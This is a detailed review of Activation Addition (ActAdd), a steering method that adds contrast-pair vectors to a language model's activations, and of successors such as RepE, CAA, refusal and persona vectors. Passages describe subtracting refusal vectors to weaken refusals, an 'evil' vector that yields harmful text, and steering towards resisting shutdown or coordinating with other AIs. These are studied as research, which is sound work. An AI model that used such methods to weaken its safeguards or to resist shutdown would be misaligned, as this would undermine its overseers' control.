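# Activation Addition (ActAdd), Lisa Thiergart's part in it, and its influence on later activation steering research

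## How ActAdd works, what its authors claimed, and what Thiergart contributed

Activation Addition, or ActAdd, is a method for changing what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. It needs no retraining and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. To get warmer text, for instance, a user runs the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", records its internal state for each, subtracts the second from the first, and adds the difference while the model processes another prompt. According to *Activation Engineering*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, Alex Turner and four others announced the method in a post on 13 May 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues expanded the post into a paper, *Activation Addition* (2023), which they kept enlarging until October 2024.

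Most of their tests used GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After the team added the "Love" minus "Hate" difference, it generated "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked that example from thirty attempts and most of its other examples from three, and disclosed both numbers.

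Turner's team called this kind of work activation engineering, also known as activation steering. It changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations during use, without changing its weights.

### From two prompts to a steering vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL). Each layer reads this list and adds to its values. The values at a given layer and position are called an activation. Layers also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, but never backwards. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

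ActAdd starts from a contrast pair, two texts that differ mainly in the property the user wants to steer. The user pads the shorter text with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations just before some chosen layer *l*. Subtracting one record from the other gives the steering vector. The user multiplies it by a coefficient *c*, which sets its strength, then starts a forward pass on the real prompt, pauses before layer *l*, adds the scaled vector beginning at token position *a*, and lets the pass continue. In symbols, with h₊ and h₋ for the two recordings and h* for the prompt's own activations at the matching positions:

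h* → h* + c (h₊ − h₋)

ActAdd doesn't change the network's weights or use gradient descent, the repeated small corrections used to train it. The user still has to choose the two texts, the layer and the coefficient. Turner and colleagues typically used coefficients between 3 and 15 in absolute value.

The original post gives a simplified example with one number in place of each list of 1,600 numbers. The prompt is "I love dogs", which has four positions because the software puts a marker in front of every text. The steering text is the word "wedding", so its recording has two entries, −10 for the marker and +36 for the word.

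| Just before layer 6 | Marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's own activations | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" recording, c = 1 | −10 | +36 | | |
| After the addition | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

With a coefficient of 2, the user would add −20 and +72 instead. The later layers then process the altered numbers as usual. Because these layers carry information from earlier words to later ones, a change at "I" can affect what the model writes after "dogs".

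This toy case leaves out the subtraction, which matters a good deal in practice. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left GPT-2-XL as abusive as before. Even subtracting the activations for a blank space helped, and the team suggested this might be because it removes whatever any text would contribute. Subtraction also leaves the first position unchanged, because every text begins with the same marker and nothing later can influence that position, so the two marker entries cancel exactly.

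### What came before

Before ActAdd, researchers had spent a decade doing arithmetic on the vectors that neural networks use to represent meaning. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that in a network trained on word contexts, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers working on image generators later averaged the internal vectors for smiling faces, subtracted the average for unsmiling ones, and used the resulting "smile vector" to put smiles on new faces.

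The nearest predecessor in language models is the work of Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), who made a small frozen GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence by adding a vector to its activations. Each vector required a new search by gradient descent, starting from random numbers, whereas ActAdd requires no search. They could also shift sentiment by doing arithmetic on the vectors. Li and colleagues (2023) independently developed a method similar to ActAdd, called inference-time intervention. Unlike ActAdd, it requires labelled data. They used labelled true and false statements to find the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) whose activations best separated the two, then pushed those heads towards "true" at every new token.

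Turner's group had earlier used a similar method on a small network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations during a run made the mouse ignore the cheese. Thiergart was also an author of that work, with Turner and Peli Grietzer.

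### Thiergart's part

According to the post's contribution statement, Turner had the idea for activation additions, led the team, designed many of the experiments and found many of the vectors. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and produced the quantitative results, David Udell wrote much of the text, and Ulisse Mini handled infrastructure. Lisa Thiergart had the idea of varying the position where the vector is added, built that feature, ran the experiment on it and wrote it up, and also worked on the theory of how and why the method works. Thiergart is second of six authors on the paper and is credited there with helping to manage the project.

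Turner was then Thiergart's mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Thiergart joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the summer of 2023, and MIRI's staff biography, *Lisa Thiergart*, says the two pioneered activation steering during the MATS period. A more recent profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also titled *Lisa Thiergart*, uses the same verb. "Pioneered" is generous, since Turner and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, credited Subramani's group and Hernandez, Li and Andreas with pioneering activation engineering. The ActAdd team could fairly claim that getting the vector directly from a pair of ordinary phrases was new.

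A steering vector usually covers fewer tokens than the prompt does, so the user has to choose which tokens to add it to. To test the effect of position, Thiergart added a vector made from "wedding" minus a blank space at the front, middle or end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", before layer 6 and with a coefficient of 1. Thiergart sampled 100 completions for each position and counted wedding words, which averaged 0.70 per completion at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. The front and middle positions gave coherent text, but at the end position many completions broke down grammatically where the prompt stopped and the model's own writing began.

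A further check, with the vector on the last word, "said", at a coefficient of 4, suggests why. Four of the five most likely next tokens were related to weddings, including "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". These four can't follow "and said", but a reader of the post pointed out that they can all follow "wedding", so at that position the model was continuing the injected word instead of the sentence. The team guessed that an addition at the last position leaves the model no time to recover before it has to produce a token.

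I would not rely on the small rise from 0.70 to 0.87, because it comes from one prompt and one vector, and the 0.87 was measured on damaged text. The incoherence from adding the vector at the end is a more reliable finding. The team acted on it by fixing *a* at the front for all the paper's experiments, and the paper repeats the warning about the last position. Contrastive activation addition, a successor built on Llama 2, instead adds its vector at every position after the prompt.

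### Five claims

Together, the post and the paper make five claims that later research has challenged. The first is that one contrast pair is enough to steer a model, with no optimization. The second is that steering preserves the model's general abilities, and the third is that it can do things prompting cannot. The fourth is that its success is evidence that models represent concepts as linear directions, meaning that moving along a fixed line in the space of activations corresponds to more or less of a concept. The fifth is that steering may help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

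One such pair is enough to steer the model. Using the prompt about the friend, Turner and colleagues added "weddings" minus a blank at each of the 48 layers in turn and generated 200 completions per layer. At the sixth layer, which worked best, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding word, against about 2% without steering. That is a large effect from a vector that takes two short runs of the model to make, but it covers only one topic and one prompt, at the best of 48 settings. Completions at that layer averaged nearly 1.8 wedding words, while Thiergart's front placement had averaged 0.70 with the same prompt, layer and coefficient. The words used to make the two vectors differ by a plural "s", and differences in sampling may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to be wary of treating either figure as *the* strength of a wedding vector.

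The team also reported many failures. In an hour of trying, they found no vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. Their best attempt, "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", produced a passage that defined an "appelle" as a mare. A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase whenever it appeared produced gibberish. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same pair in lower case, with a space before "anger", did almost nothing, although the two vectors were of comparable size. Several vectors also worked on the larger Llama-1-13B, but those for anger, for avoiding talk of injury and for placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not. One pair could be enough, but the team had no rule for predicting which pairs would work.

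Later versions of the paper added standard benchmarks and a claim of state-of-the-art performance. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, from .134 to .112, but made its output slightly less fluent and relevant. For Llama-3-8B, a newer Meta model, the drop in toxicity was only about 5%.

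The evidence for the claim is weaker on the sentiment test. The task was to give positive completions to the openings of negative film reviews, and a separate classifier judged the results. ActAdd had the top score, 0.669, but on Llama 3. On OPT it scored 0.564, below the 0.624 of PREADD-S, a rival method that compares a model's predictions with and without an added instruction and amplifies the difference. ActAdd's text on OPT was far more fluent, which matters because it is easy to score well on sentiment with badly written text. Still, its top score is due in good part to the newer model. The results support a more modest claim, that ActAdd was competitive on sentiment and lost less fluency than PREADD-S.

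**The team claimed that the model's general abilities survive steering.** Their evidence was mostly perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. A steered-to-unsteered ratio below 1 means that steering made the text easier to predict. They tested the wedding vector on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a wedding word. The ratio stayed at about 1 for documents with no wedding words and fell to roughly 0.96 where such words made up 3% of the text. (The paper gives the ratio as −exp(X̄), where X̄ is the mean gain in log-probability. That would be negative, so the intended formula must be exp(−X̄).) The team also gave the model 29,774 fill-in-the-blank questions from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, such as what a salad spinner removes. Accuracy was nearly identical with and without the wedding vector.

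Both results are real, but the test conditions were lenient. Even without steering, GPT-2-XL ranked the right answer first on only about a tenth of the ConceptNet questions, so it had little ability to lose, and Turner and colleagues concede that the model is too weak for any test of reasoning. In the post's own sweep of layers, adding the wedding vector anywhere before layer 9 made unrelated sentences about the shipping industry noticeably harder to predict, while adding it at layers 10 to 17 was harmless. The 90% success rate comes from layer 6, so the strongest steering and the best preservation were measured at different settings.

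The coefficient sets the strength of the added vector. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 for the wedding vector began to damage the model's performance, but the demonstrations used coefficients as high as 15, and the team admitted that some of these had probably degraded the model. The team also did not understand where the limit lay. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000, while a longer wedding vector wrecked the output at 100. The team's later list, *open problems in activation engineering*, still includes the question of how too large a coefficient breaks a model.

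The team claimed that steering does what prompting cannot. To test whether adding a wedding vector just has the same effect as putting the word "weddings" in the prompt, they compared a model steered with the vector at layer 16 to an unmodified model that had the word placed in front of each sentence.

| Perplexity ratio (lower is better) | Steering | Prepending "weddings" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
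| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector and the prepended word do about equally well on wedding text, but the prepended word makes unrelated text 13% harder to predict, while the vector does not. A second test also suggests that the vector doesn't work just like an added word. The team took the raw token codes for "Anger" and "Calm", from before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. This did not make the text angrier, which indicates that the first twenty layers produce much of what the working vector contains.

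I find this convincing evidence against the back-door theory, but it shows almost nothing about how ActAdd compares with ordinary prompting. As the team itself remarked, someone who wanted a model to talk about weddings would ask it to, rather than put the word "weddings" in front of a sentence, and the team did not compare ActAdd with a sensible instruction. The remaining case for ActAdd over prompting is that a user can raise a coefficient gradually and a vector takes up no room in the prompt. Turner and colleagues also hypothesize that some properties of a model are beyond the reach of any prompt.

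The team claimed that concepts are linear directions. Researchers often look for a concept inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Adding a vector and watching the output change does show use, and this is the best part of the team's argument. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector came from two isolated words but worked on unrelated sentences. Random vectors of the same size as "Anger" minus "Calm" had little visible effect on the text. The random vector the team measured even shifted next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, so the anger vector's effect on the text was specific to its direction. In brief trials, a love vector and a wedding vector also worked at the same time.

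It is harder to say how far this generalizes. A working vector shows only that one direction has the intended effect on the prompts tested. When the team found no working vector, as with French, the model may have had no direction for the concept, or the pair of phrases may have been badly chosen. The team also noted that the wedding vector could have its effect even if GPT-2-XL contained no "wedding" direction.

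The claim that ActAdd may help alignment was the reason for the work, and it has the least evidence behind it. Turner thought that a network's weights hold many skills and possible goals, while its activations determine which are active at a given moment, so editing activations might switch goals in a way that retraining does not. The maze network fits this view. For language models, Turner listed three conditions: the network must already contain machinery for, say, being helpful; some direction must engage that machinery without disrupting the rest; and a pair of texts must exist that differ mainly along that direction. On this account, steering cannot replace training, because it can only engage machinery that training has already produced.

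The post acknowledged that the method might permit only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". It also described a more informative test, in which researchers would instruct a capable model to keep a secret unless given a password, check that it keeps the secret under questioning, and then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes it reveal the secret. Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

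## Representation engineering and contrastive activation addition

Turner's team had tested ActAdd mostly on GPT-2-XL, a small model that only continues text. By the end of 2023, two other papers had applied steering vectors to Llama 2 Chat, Meta's family of 7- to 70-billion-parameter models trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. With a chat model, researchers could try to steer traits that matter for alignment, such as honesty, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both papers cite ActAdd, but their main vectors come from many examples instead of a single contrast pair.

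### Reading concepts as well as steering them

Zou, Phan and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, the earlier of the two papers, in October 2023. They proposed studying a network through its representations, the patterns of activity across many neurons, instead of through single neurons and the circuits connecting them. Their approach, RepE, combines reading concepts from a model's activations with controlling the model by changing those activations.

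Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd as the culmination of a series of blog posts. They say that activation engineering adds vectors to a frozen model, whereas RepE also uses vectors to monitor a model and trains models to have particular representations. ActAdd was one of many influences on their work. They also cite word-vector arithmetic, edited image generators, probes and inference-time intervention, and they took their general outlook from neuroscience.

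To read a concept, the team shows the model texts in which the concept varies, each followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of happiness is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model answers, and take the differences between pairs of these activations. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the differences vary most, called the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough to find it, and they need no labels. The team scores a new text by taking the dot product of its activation and the reading vector. For a behaviour such as lying, the team instead runs the model with instructions to be honest and again with instructions to be dishonest.

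An honesty vector made this way distinguished the two instructions in new examples more than 90% of the time. The team turned it into a lie detector, but the detector also reacted to talk about lying. It flagged the words "say that I did better" in an answer where the model explained why it would not lie about a grade. A similar detector for immorality flagged "use the gun" in harmless text.

A vector that detects a concept well may still steer a model badly. The team compared several ways of finding a direction in the 13B model for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, gave the most accurate classifier, but adding its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. A difference in means did best overall in tests of classification, steering and removing the direction. This supports the ActAdd team's argument that adding a vector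 can show something a probe can't.

The simplest way to control the model is to add the reading vector, which pushes every input the same way. A *contrast vector* differs for each input. The user runs each new question with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", then adds the difference in activations to the ordinary run. Because a change at one layer affects all the later ones, the team computes and adds the difference one layer at a time, starting with the earliest. ActAdd similarly subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, but it computes its vector once and reuses it.

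Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, avoids the extra runs by training the model. The team attaches small trainable matrices to the attention weights and adjusts them until the model's activations approach a target:

target = r + α v_contrast + β v_reading

Here r is the original model's activation on the same text, and α and β set the strength of the two vectors. After training, the user can merge the matrices into the model, which then runs at its usual speed. LoRRA therefore lacks a defining feature of ActAdd, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

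The team compared these methods on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They included a modified ActAdd, which uses the difference between the two instructions' activations at their last token, and found that it worked better than the original.

| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Modified ActAdd | 33.7 | 38.8 |
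| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

ActAdd gained less than three points on either model. The reading vector used more examples but scored only 0.4 points higher than ActAdd on the smaller model and 3.6 points higher on the larger. Computing a new vector for each question improved scores much more, but it takes over three times as much computation when the model runs. LoRRA kept most of that gain with almost no extra computation at that stage.

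These results also bear on the ActAdd team's claim that steering can do what prompting cannot. Zou and colleagues found that telling the model to be truthful did not raise its score, but steering with the difference between two such instructions raised it by 17 to 18 points. On the 13B model, however, a better prompt closed most of the gap. When they asked the unsteered model to describe how truthful each answer was and converted its replies into numbers, it scored 50.3, higher than with every steering method except the contrast vector. On the 7B model, the same prompting method scored only 32.2, so steering had a clear advantage there.

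In a test more directly related to alignment, the team used LoRRA to train models away from immoral and power-seeking behaviour and had them play text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The 7B model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. The change in immorality was modest, but it affected the model's choices over whole games, which went well beyond anything the ActAdd team had tried.

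### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is a more direct descendant of ActAdd. Its lead author, Nina Rimsky (later Nina Panickssery), worked on it at MATS, and Turner is a co-author. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) describe CAA as similar to ActAdd and say they changed the method mainly to reduce noise. Any two phrases differ in many ways besides the intended one, so CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, which should cancel most of the accidental differences.

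Their contrast pairs are multiple-choice questions. Each pair repeats the same question with the same two options, and only the final answer letter differs. One question, for example, asks the model to accept a new core goal. Option A agrees and option B objects, so for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected or changed, the text ending in "A" is the positive example. The team records the activation at the answer letter and computes

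v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(q, y₊) − a(q, y₋)]

where D is the set of pairs, a is the activation at the chosen layer, q is the question, and y₊ and y₋ are the letters that match and oppose the behaviour.

To check whether a single answer letter could represent a trait like sycophancy, the team let the model continue after each letter. It usually went on to justify the answer it had apparently given. In one question, a Sikh user asks which of two statements about Sikh teachings the model agrees with. After the flattering answer, the model wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree", while after the other it politely pointed out that there are many spiritual paths. The activations always clustered by letter, but in later layers they also separated by behaviour, which is the difference the averaging is meant to keep.

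CAA adds this vector at every token position after the prompt, while ActAdd adds its vector at the start of the prompt. The team scaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common size and then multiplied them by a coefficient, usually −1 or +1. Making a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

Rimsky and colleagues criticise ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours, for being fragile to changes in the prompt, and for having been tested only on GPT-2-XL. The last point was out of date, because by mid-November 2023, about a month before CAA appeared, the public version of the ActAdd paper included repeats on two larger models. Turner and colleagues had reproduced the wedding vector's main effects on GPT-J-6B, but their results on Llama-13B were mixed, which supports the complaint about inconsistency.

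CAA's own results are uneven too. The team tested seven behaviours, with 50 test questions for each. The multiple-choice score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour. For open-ended answers, GPT-4 rated how strongly the text showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Behaviour | Multiple choice at −1 / 0 / +1 | Open-ended at −1 / 0 / +1 |
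|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
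| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

(The team labels the shutdown row "survival instinct", but its scoring runs the other way: GPT-4 gave high marks to answers that were comfortable with being switched off.)

Most rows show the intended change, and the effect on corrigibility is large in both formats. Refusal and sycophancy, the two behaviours that later researchers studied most, fit this pattern less well. The refusal vector worked well on multiple-choice questions, where the 13B model's score rose from 0.56 at a multiplier of −1 to 0.78 unsteered and 0.86 at +1. But in the 7B model's open-ended answers, the refusal rating stayed near 4.6 whether the team added or subtracted the vector.

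Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy in the 13B model's multiple-choice answers, but adding the vector did not increase it. The scores were 0.56 with the vector subtracted, 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector added. In the 7B model's open-ended answers, the rating rose steadily from 0.26 with the vector subtracted to 1.26 with it added, but 1.26 out of 10 is still very little sycophancy. A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers was thus a poor guide to its effect on free text, which is what users of a chat model see.

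Prompting did better against steering than it had in the ActAdd experiments. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the 13B model always to refuse requests raised the multiple-choice refusal score to 0.95 by itself, compared with 0.86 from steering. Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might do better still, and argue that CAA is more reliable because nobody has to search for the right wording. But CAA also requires a search, for the best layer and coefficient, as well as several hundred suitable questions.

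The team also finetuned the 7B model, retraining its weights on the same questions. On multiple choice, finetuning towards a behaviour beat adding the vector for six of the seven behaviours. The exception was sycophancy, where finetuning lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.48. In open-ended answers, finetuning did better on five behaviours. The team did not try to optimise its finetuning, so these comparisons probably understate what finetuning can do.

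The stronger argument for CAA is that it can be used on top of finetuning, although the results were again mixed. In a model finetuned for corrigibility, adding the vector raised the open-ended rating from 6.49 to 7.28. In a model finetuned against immediate rewards, the vector raised the rating from 0.92 to 6.00, far above the original model's 1.65. But a model finetuned to resist shutdown scored 0.00 at every coefficient, and in a model finetuned to refuse, the refusal vector lowered the refusal rating from 5.34 to 4.42.

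To check for side effects, the team used MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and measured the average probability that the 13B model gave to the correct one of two answers. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Adding vectors gave scores between 0.59 and 0.65, and subtracting them gave scores between 0.57 and 0.64. Rimsky and colleagues conclude that CAA does minimal damage, which is fair for most of the vectors. But guessing would score 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score by 0.06 and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it by 0.05, and these are the two vectors a developer would most want to subtract. Subtracting the sycophancy vector improved the 13B model's TruthfulQA score by 0.02, which is less than the drop on MMLU.

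CAA strengthened the case that models represent such traits as directions. A vector taken from layer 13 of the 7B model also worked at other layers up to about layer 17, after which its effect dropped steeply. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2, before Meta's chat training, also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15, so the directions apparently existed before chat training and largely survived it. The vectors could also be used to read the model's activations, much as in RepE. Activations at "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal vector, while those at the words describing the forbidden act pointed away from it.

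### Changing the addition itself

RepE and CAA mainly changed how the steering vector is derived, while some later work has changed how it is applied. A practical weakness of addition is that the right coefficient depends on the size of the activations, which grows from layer to layer. Turner and colleagues found that at a coefficient of 10, their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to. Models rescale their activations before each processing step, so the team estimated that about 90% of the next layer's input came from the vector and only 10% from the prompt.

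Rotation avoids this problem. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, note that because of the rescaling, the direction of an activation matters much more than its length. They choose a plane that contains the behaviour's direction, b₁, and a second direction at right angles to it, b₂. They then turn the part of the activation that lies in this plane, p, to a chosen angle θ:

h → h − p + |p| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

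Rotation preserves the activation's length and leaves its components outside the plane unchanged. The user sets an angle instead of a coefficient, and the angle means the same thing at every layer. Vu and Nguyen describe activation addition as a special case of rotation, since adding a vector and rescaling the result also turns the activation towards that vector, by less than 180 degrees. The equivalence is not exact, because addition turns each activation in its own plane, whereas their method uses one fixed plane for all of them. Even with rotation, two models with 3 billion parameters often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, until the team rotated only activations that already pointed towards the behaviour.

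Another variation is to edit only part of the activation. A CAA vector for the 7B Llama 2 model alters all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at each position. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that some of those changes help while others do nothing or cause harm. Their method, AUSteer, compares positive and negative examples and counts how often each number is higher in the positive one. It selects up to 100 of the most consistent numbers and multiplies each by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

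On five reasoning and arithmetic tests, the 7B model averaged 56.0% without steering, 58.5% with CAA and 61.3% with the better version of AUSteer. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right numbers. In a separate check on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, choosing them at random lowered the score by 4.9 points, while going back to adding a fixed vector lowered it by 1.9. However, these tests measure correct answers rather than the traits that Rimsky and colleagues designed CAA to steer.

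Turner and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their 2023 work on ActAdd. On one prompt, adding only the first 1,120 of the wedding vector's 1,600 numbers produced more wedding talk than adding the whole vector. They could not explain the result. Feng and colleagues reached their method another way, using CAA as a baseline and citing ActAdd only as earlier work.

ActAdd also remains in use under its own name. IBM's toolkit for steering language models, AI Steerability 360, includes it as a named method.

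## Later vectors for refusal and sycophancy, and steering with sparse autoencoder features

CAA's vectors for refusal and sycophancy worked inconsistently, especially in free text. Researchers have since tried such vectors on larger models and examined what the vectors contain. Others have steered with directions that a separate network learns from the model's activations, instead of vectors computed from contrast pairs.

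### Refusal

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether CAA still works as models grow. They used Rimsky's multiple-choice questions to make refusal vectors for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time and recorded how often the model chose the refusing answer. Steering worked best at layers about 40% of the way through each model.

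The effect shrank with size. The team fitted this curve to the three models:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest change that steering produced and x is the model's size, apparently in billions of parameters. The curve gives a change of about 21 percentage points at 7B, 9 at 13B and 8 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between the two smaller models. A curve with three free constants will fit three data points closely whatever the true trend, so the fit is weak evidence for a "scaling law". The team suspects that the extra computation in a larger model drowns out the vector. However, they leave stronger vectors to future work, so a larger coefficient might restore the effect.

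At every model size, subtracting the vector changed the answers more than adding it did. Ali and colleagues suggest that chat training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. These results all come from multiple-choice questions, which had predicted free-text behavior poorly in CAA's own tests.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues, including CAA's lead author, traced refusal in chat models to a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found this account incomplete. They collected 11 sets of prompts that models decline or ought to decline. Some were harmful, while others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. One set held harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they computed a difference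 in means between 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones.

The 11 vectors pointed in clearly different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The vectors for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to the vectors for vague or impossible requests.

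The vectors had similar effects when the team used them for steering. The team tested them on 200 prompts, half of which Gemma should refuse, chosen so that the unsteered model was wrong on half of each kind. With any of the vectors added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Accuracy therefore stayed at about 50%, because the vectors made the model more likely to refuse but no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

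This similarity is partly due to the strength chosen, because the vectors' effects can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths the team saw the same trade-off, though the vectors for vague or impossible requests took effect more gradually. One exception was Alibaba's Qwen 7B, where the vector for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%.

The wording of the refusals did depend on the vector. The vector from prompts that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that the model isn't human, and the vector from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

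To explain this pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They looked for features that were active more often when the model rightly refused than when it rightly complied. A small core of these features recurred across the 11 sets, and a larger number were specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Adding the average direction of a set's top ten features also increased refusals of both kinds. On this account, each of the 11 vectors combines a shared core of features, which makes the model refuse, with other features that affect how it refuses.

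### Sycophancy and persona vectors

Making a CAA vector requires hundreds of suitable questions, but Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be made from just a trait's name and a short description. Lambert (2025) explains the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The user averages its activations over all the tokens of each response, then subtracts the average for responses to the suppressing prompts from the average for the others. The user then picks the layer where the vector steers most strongly.

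The result is a difference in means that the user adds as in CAA, but it comes from the model's own whole responses instead of single answer letters.

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the model expressed a trait as they raised the coefficient. Sycophancy grew from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. With an "evil" vector, a coefficient of 0.5 made advice slightly less ethical, and 2.5 produced harmful content with apparent enthusiasm. They also used the vectors to read the model's activations, as in RepE. The dot product of the vector with the activation at a prompt's last token predicted how strongly the trait would appear in the answer. The team could also flag training examples likely to instil a trait. Adding the vector during finetuning helped prevent the model from acquiring the trait, because the weights then had to shift less in that direction to fit the data.

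The textbook author Lambert traces persona vectors back through RepE to word-vector arithmetic, and describes the work of Turner and colleagues as a practical version of the same idea. Shared authors provide a firmer, though indirect, connection. Turner worked on both ActAdd and CAA, CAA's lead author worked on the 2024 refusal paper, and Arditi worked on that paper and on persona vectors.

A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't made from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when playing the role and when acting as its usual assistant. They compared these with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test questions came from a survey of philosophers' views, and in each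 one the user stated an opinion before asking for the model's.

Vectors for three critical roles had on average 68% of CAA's effect on the model's preference for the flattering answer, measured in log-probability, in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. In Gemma, the Skeptic vector cut the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.9 from CAA. Yet the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the CAA vector, so for sycophancy, as for refusal, quite different directions can have similar effects.

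The Qwen result is weaker than it looks at 98%, because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy in that model. Some of the effect, including CAA's, may therefore come from any disturbance of the model. The role names also didn't reliably predict what the vectors would do. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the team had to subtract them to reduce it.

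Another difficulty is that a vector meant for sycophancy may capture agreement in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), researchers made a vector from casually worded prompts, which drew sycophantic agreement 93% of the time. Steering against sycophancy reduced the model's agreement with correct factual statements by only 3% when the wording was casual, but by 30% when it was neutral. Testing the vector only on casually worded prompts would have missed most of this reduction.

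*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reported better results. The researchers computed separate difference-in-means vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise. In three models, adding the first vector increased sycophantic agreement without changing the other two behaviours. The choice of contrasting examples probably matters here, since a vector can only separate sycophantic from genuine agreement if the examples used to compute it do.

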